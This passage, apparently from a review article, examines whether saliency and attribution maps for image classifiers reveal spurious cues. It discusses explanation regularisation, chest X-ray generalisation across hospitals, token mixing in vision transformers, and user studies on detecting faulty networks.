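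Such results don't establish that the alignment caused the gain, because the masks give the network extra information. The method in *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds small regions that are enough for the network's answer and penalises those outside the object. On Saliency-Bench, a set of everyday photographs, it raised ResNet-101's accuracy from 41.2% to 55.9%, and the share of maps that hit the object rose from 45% to 56%. But two control methods that used the same masks only to replace backgrounds, with no penalty on attributions, reached accuracies of 55.9% and 56.3%.

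Their attribution method averaged 68.6% accuracy over six comparisons, against 67.6% and 67.4% for the controls. Older methods sometimes improved the maps but lowered accuracy. For a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs, one such method raised the share of maps that hit the object from 87% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.1%. All these accuracies were measured on images from the same source as the training images.

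Training without expert masks can also improve attribution maps. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) obtained sharper maps that centred more on skin lesions, though some still marked hairs. They judged the maps by eye and didn't test whether the networks generalised better.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to classify brain tumours and to produce consistent maps when an image was flipped or cropped. The map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of images, up from 27.2%, but tests of whether the marked pixels mattered to the network gave mixed results. Scores improved when important pixels were restored first, worsened when they were deleted first, and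 did not change when whole regions were removed. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94% although the brightest point fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. Those maps may correctly show what the network used, because earlier work showed that the rest of the scan can reveal the type of tumour in this dataset.

### Maps as a warning at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH, without any special training for better maps. They then tested both networks on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

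For the convolutional network, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the region marked by radiologists for 48.7% of findings at the NIH, 54.1% at Stanford and 32.7% in Hanoi. On the findings that each hospital shared with the NIH, the network's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, so anyone who used the maps to predict where the network would do well would have got the order wrong. This doesn't prove that better maps go with worse generalisation, because the hospitals also differed in their mix of diseases, the quality of their labels and the way radiologists marked the findings.

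Chapagai and colleagues mainly asked whether a map can reveal that a particular positive finding is wrong. For each map, they divided the share of importance inside the chest by the chest's share of the image area. They then measured how well this ratio separated correct findings from false alarms. For the convolutional network, the ratio's AUC was 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three, with AUCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

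Combining the ratio with confidence didn't help either. Among predictions with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. Adding the ratio to an error detector fitted at the NIH therefore made it worse in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably came from the different mix of findings, since the ratio predicted errors at close to chance level within individual findings at both places.

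The chest is a very coarse target for attribution maps. If a network mistakes a harmless shadow in the chest for a tumour, its map still highlights the chest and looks as plausible as a correct one. A tighter region might work better, but nobody has a radiologist's outline for each new patient.

### Evidence stored away from its source

A map may correctly identify an important location inside the network but still mislead readers about which part of the picture supplied the evidence. In a vision transformer, tokens exchange information in each layer, so a late-layer token for a bird's beak may also contain information about its legs. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this by training simple classifiers to predict attributes such as bill shape from the tokens of a single body part. They compared the classifiers'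 average precision for the correct part with that for the other parts. A difference near zero means the wrong parts predict the attribute almost as well as the correct one.

When DINOv3, a recent pre-trained transformer, processed the whole image before the researchers selected a part's tokens, the difference was 0.019 for birds and 0.036 for faces. When they kept the parts separate from the first layer on, it rose to 0.070 for birds and 0.266 for faces. All seven transformers they tested both ways showed the same pattern. The comparison matters because the parts of real birds are correlated, so one part can predict another's colour even if no information passes between them.

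One test on chest X-rays measured how often the part that most strongly indicated a finding overlapped with the radiologists' outline. For a transformer trained on X-rays, keeping the parts separate raised this from 53% to 62% of cases. A new two-stage model that also learned the parts reached 76%, compared with 58% for a single-stage version. Some of that gain may be because the two-stage model tends to learn larger parts, since a single shared pixel counted as overlap.

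A network's features at an object's location can also contain information about the background. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) studied networks that outline and label objects. It trained them on images in which the background matched the label 95% of the time. A simple classifier could then predict the background from the features at the object's location.

The final answer may not depend on this information. If it does, the maps most likely to mislead are those from deep layers, such as Grad-CAM, because input gradients and occlusion trace an effect back to the original pixels. If the knee network were a transformer, an early layer could copy information about the hospital tag into the tokens for the joint. A Grad-CAM map from the last block might then be bright over the joint even though the diagnosis depended on the tag. Deleting the tag's tokens before the first layer would reveal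 this reliance, because no layer could copy from them.

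## Whether people detect a wrong cue when shown attribution maps

Even a correct attribution map helps only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. Early evidence was encouraging. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested this with a network deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw the network's predictions, first without maps and then with them. Before seeing the maps, 10 trusted the network, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

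The study had no group that saw the pictures again without maps, so some of the change may have come from being asked twice. Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow from the pictures alone, which suggests this cue was easy to spot.

An attribution map may not show a wrong cue, people may not notice the cue on the map, or they may notice it and trust the network anyway. The wolf study can separate the last two cases because students reported both what they thought the network used and whether they trusted it. Only two students failed to mention snow after seeing the maps, but three still trusted the network, so at least one had noticed the snow and trusted the network anyway.

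### When the map does not show the cue

A map of a single image usually can't highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that distinguishes sheep from cows and relies on a red patch planted in the training data. The network misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map of that photograph did not show why. The researchers found the patch by tracing the error back to the training images and mapping which of their pixels had influenced it most.

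People may also miss a cue because it is rare. If the hospital tag appears on 5% of radiographs, an engineer who inspects 20 randomly chosen maps has a 36% chance of seeing no tagged image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* adds that maps may not reveal a shortcut in every image even when the network uses it consistently.

### Rating a faulty network for deployment

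*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* includes a study of 54 people, more than 80% of whom had experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers. For each network, they saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated whether the network was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One network was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a waterfall for Saint Bernards. The test photographs had the same backgrounds. The table shows the average ratings.

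| Map | Normal network | Network trained with matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With input gradients and SmoothGrad, participants clearly preferred the normal network. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty one slightly higher. The median ratings of the faulty network were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. They more firmly rejected other defective networks, such as one trained on random labels, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

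For all three types of map, most participants explained their ratings by saying that the faulty network's map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. The median rating with integrated gradients was still 3, so some people must have noticed a problem with the maps without rejecting the network. Every beagle in the photographs was in a canyon, and the study had no condition without maps, so it can't show how much the maps added to what participants could learn from the photographs alone.

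Adebayo and colleagues included such a condition in their 2022 study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants again rated dog-breed networks for deployment on a five-point scale. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned a randomly chosen subset of participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

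| Shown with the predictions | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants became less confident in it but did not conclusively reject it. Influential training images lowered the normal network's rating by the same amount, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

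Among the warned participants, only those with concept scores rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that, of the methods tested, only concept scores worked. But warned participants with concept scores also rated the normal network lower than unwarned ones did. The gap between the two networks was one point, the same as with SmoothGrad, so greater suspicion may explain part of the result. Concept scores do have the advantage that, if the cue is among the concepts tested, they list it by name with its score, so a warned reader doesn't have to recognise it as a bright area on a map.

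The warning made no difference to the median ratings with SmoothGrad. If people had missed the cue mainly because they didn't know to look for one, the warning should have lowered the faulty network's rating. The maps may have been the problem, since the similarity scores for tagged dogs barely distinguished faulty networks from normal ones. The median ratings also can't rule out that people saw the cue and decided it didn't matter.

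SmoothGrad's median for the faulty network was 2 in the earlier study and 3 in this one. The earlier study's cue was a whole background, which is probably easier to recognise on a map than a small tag or a blur, but the participants also differed.

### Predicting the network's answers

When people rate whether a model should be deployed, their ratings depend on how cautious they are as well as on what they have understood. Some studies avoid this problem by asking people to predict a network's answers. Someone who has worked out that a network relies on snow can predict that it will call a husky in snow a wolf.

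Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,150 online participants. Each experiment's results included about 240 of them. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without maps. One experiment repeated the wolf and husky task. The network got half of the examples wrong, so participants who simply named the animal would do badly.

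After the last round, people who had never seen maps predicted 62.9% of the network's answers correctly. Those who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1%, compared with 78.1% for occlusion maps and 78.0% for SmoothGrad. A control group, whose maps highlighted whatever stood out in the picture and were computed without the network, predicted 61.4%. The improvement therefore came from information about the network, not just from closer attention to the images. This is the best evidence here that people can learn about a background cue from maps.

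The maps did not help people predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes in ImageNet photographs. In the last round, people's accuracy was 58.8% without maps and between 54.1% and 62.6% with them. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights an ear, people can't tell whether the network responds to the ear's shape, size or colour, though for a tag or a snowy background the location may be enough to identify the cue. In their data, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. They also found that the methods with the best scores on deletion tests were not the most useful to people.

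Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a network with no planted fault. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether it would detect a cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar training images with the network's results, and half also saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps of those images. Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounted to less than one extra photograph out of 14.

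Participants also listed features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps were more likely to mention the background and colour of the horse photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may lead people to give too little weight to properties such as colour and contrast, which have no single location. If so, people shown a map could be less likely to suspect such a cue than people shown only the photographs.

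The participants also overestimated the network's accuracy. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9% of the time.

### Judging individual answers

People often use a classifier one image at a time and have to decide whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a ResNet-34's labels were right. Each person saw the label, the network's confidence and at most one kind of explanation. One method, extremal perturbation, searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score. For comparison, another group saw heatmaps of the most conspicuous object, made by a program without access to the classifier. Some test images had small changes designed to fool the network.

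| Shown with the label and confidence | Right on ImageNet images | Right on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM was no better than a heatmap unrelated to the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only unaltered ImageNet photographs and weighted them by how often each kind occurs, people with heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for those who saw only the label and confidence. But people who saw explanations also tended to accept more of the classifier's labels, and on the altered dog photographs this often meant agreeing with a wrong answer.

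This task asks participants whether the network's label is right, so it can't show whether they detect a wrong cue. If a network correctly labels a waterbird because of the water behind it, the participant should answer that the label is right. Someone who noticed the problem and rejected the label would lose a point.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested clinicians with deliberately biased models. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. The researchers randomly assigned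 about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions.

Participants' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point benefit of heatmaps with the biased models was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so heatmaps might have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

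One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, that were clearly outside the lungs. In this case the heatmaps did show that something was wrong, so the failure came later. But a diagnosis doesn't reveal whether the clinician overlooked the highlighted bones, didn't realise what they meant, or saw the problem and still accepted the prediction. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

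Attribution maps may add little for clinicians even when the predictions are useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it included (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

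### Designs that can separate the causes

Some recent studies test how people judge explanations, not whether they can detect a faulty network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether a map gave enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A convincing map of a faulty network could also get a high trust rating, so a high rating is good only if the network deserves that trust. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 online workers judged whether generated pictures matched what a classifier attended to, and whether the match was in features like shape and colour or in the context.

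*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) used a task that measures more directly whether people notice a wrong cue. The instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves and snow. Participants then looked at image patches that a model treated as important and marked those that did not focus on the right object. Because the instructions had warned every participant, the task can't show whether people would notice a wrong cue unprompted.

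An experiment that separates all three causes would need to ask participants what they think the network uses, without mentioning a cue, and then ask whether they would deploy the network. Some participants would also need to see an ideal map, which the experimenters draw to highlight only the cue. If people find the cue on the ideal map but not on the real one, the problem is in the real map. A group without maps would show how many people find the cue from the images alone, and testing participants on a normal network would show whether they reject every network.

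Suppose 100 people see an ideal map of the knee network, 80 name the hospital tag, and 70 of those reject the network. Another 100 see the real map, only 30 name the tag, and 25 of those reject the network. Most of the failures with the real map would then be due to the map, and training people to read it more carefully would probably help less than finding a better attribution method. If instead 80 people named the tag on the real map but only 25 rejected the network, a better map would help little, and the engineer would need to show them what happens when she pastes the tag onto a healthy knee.
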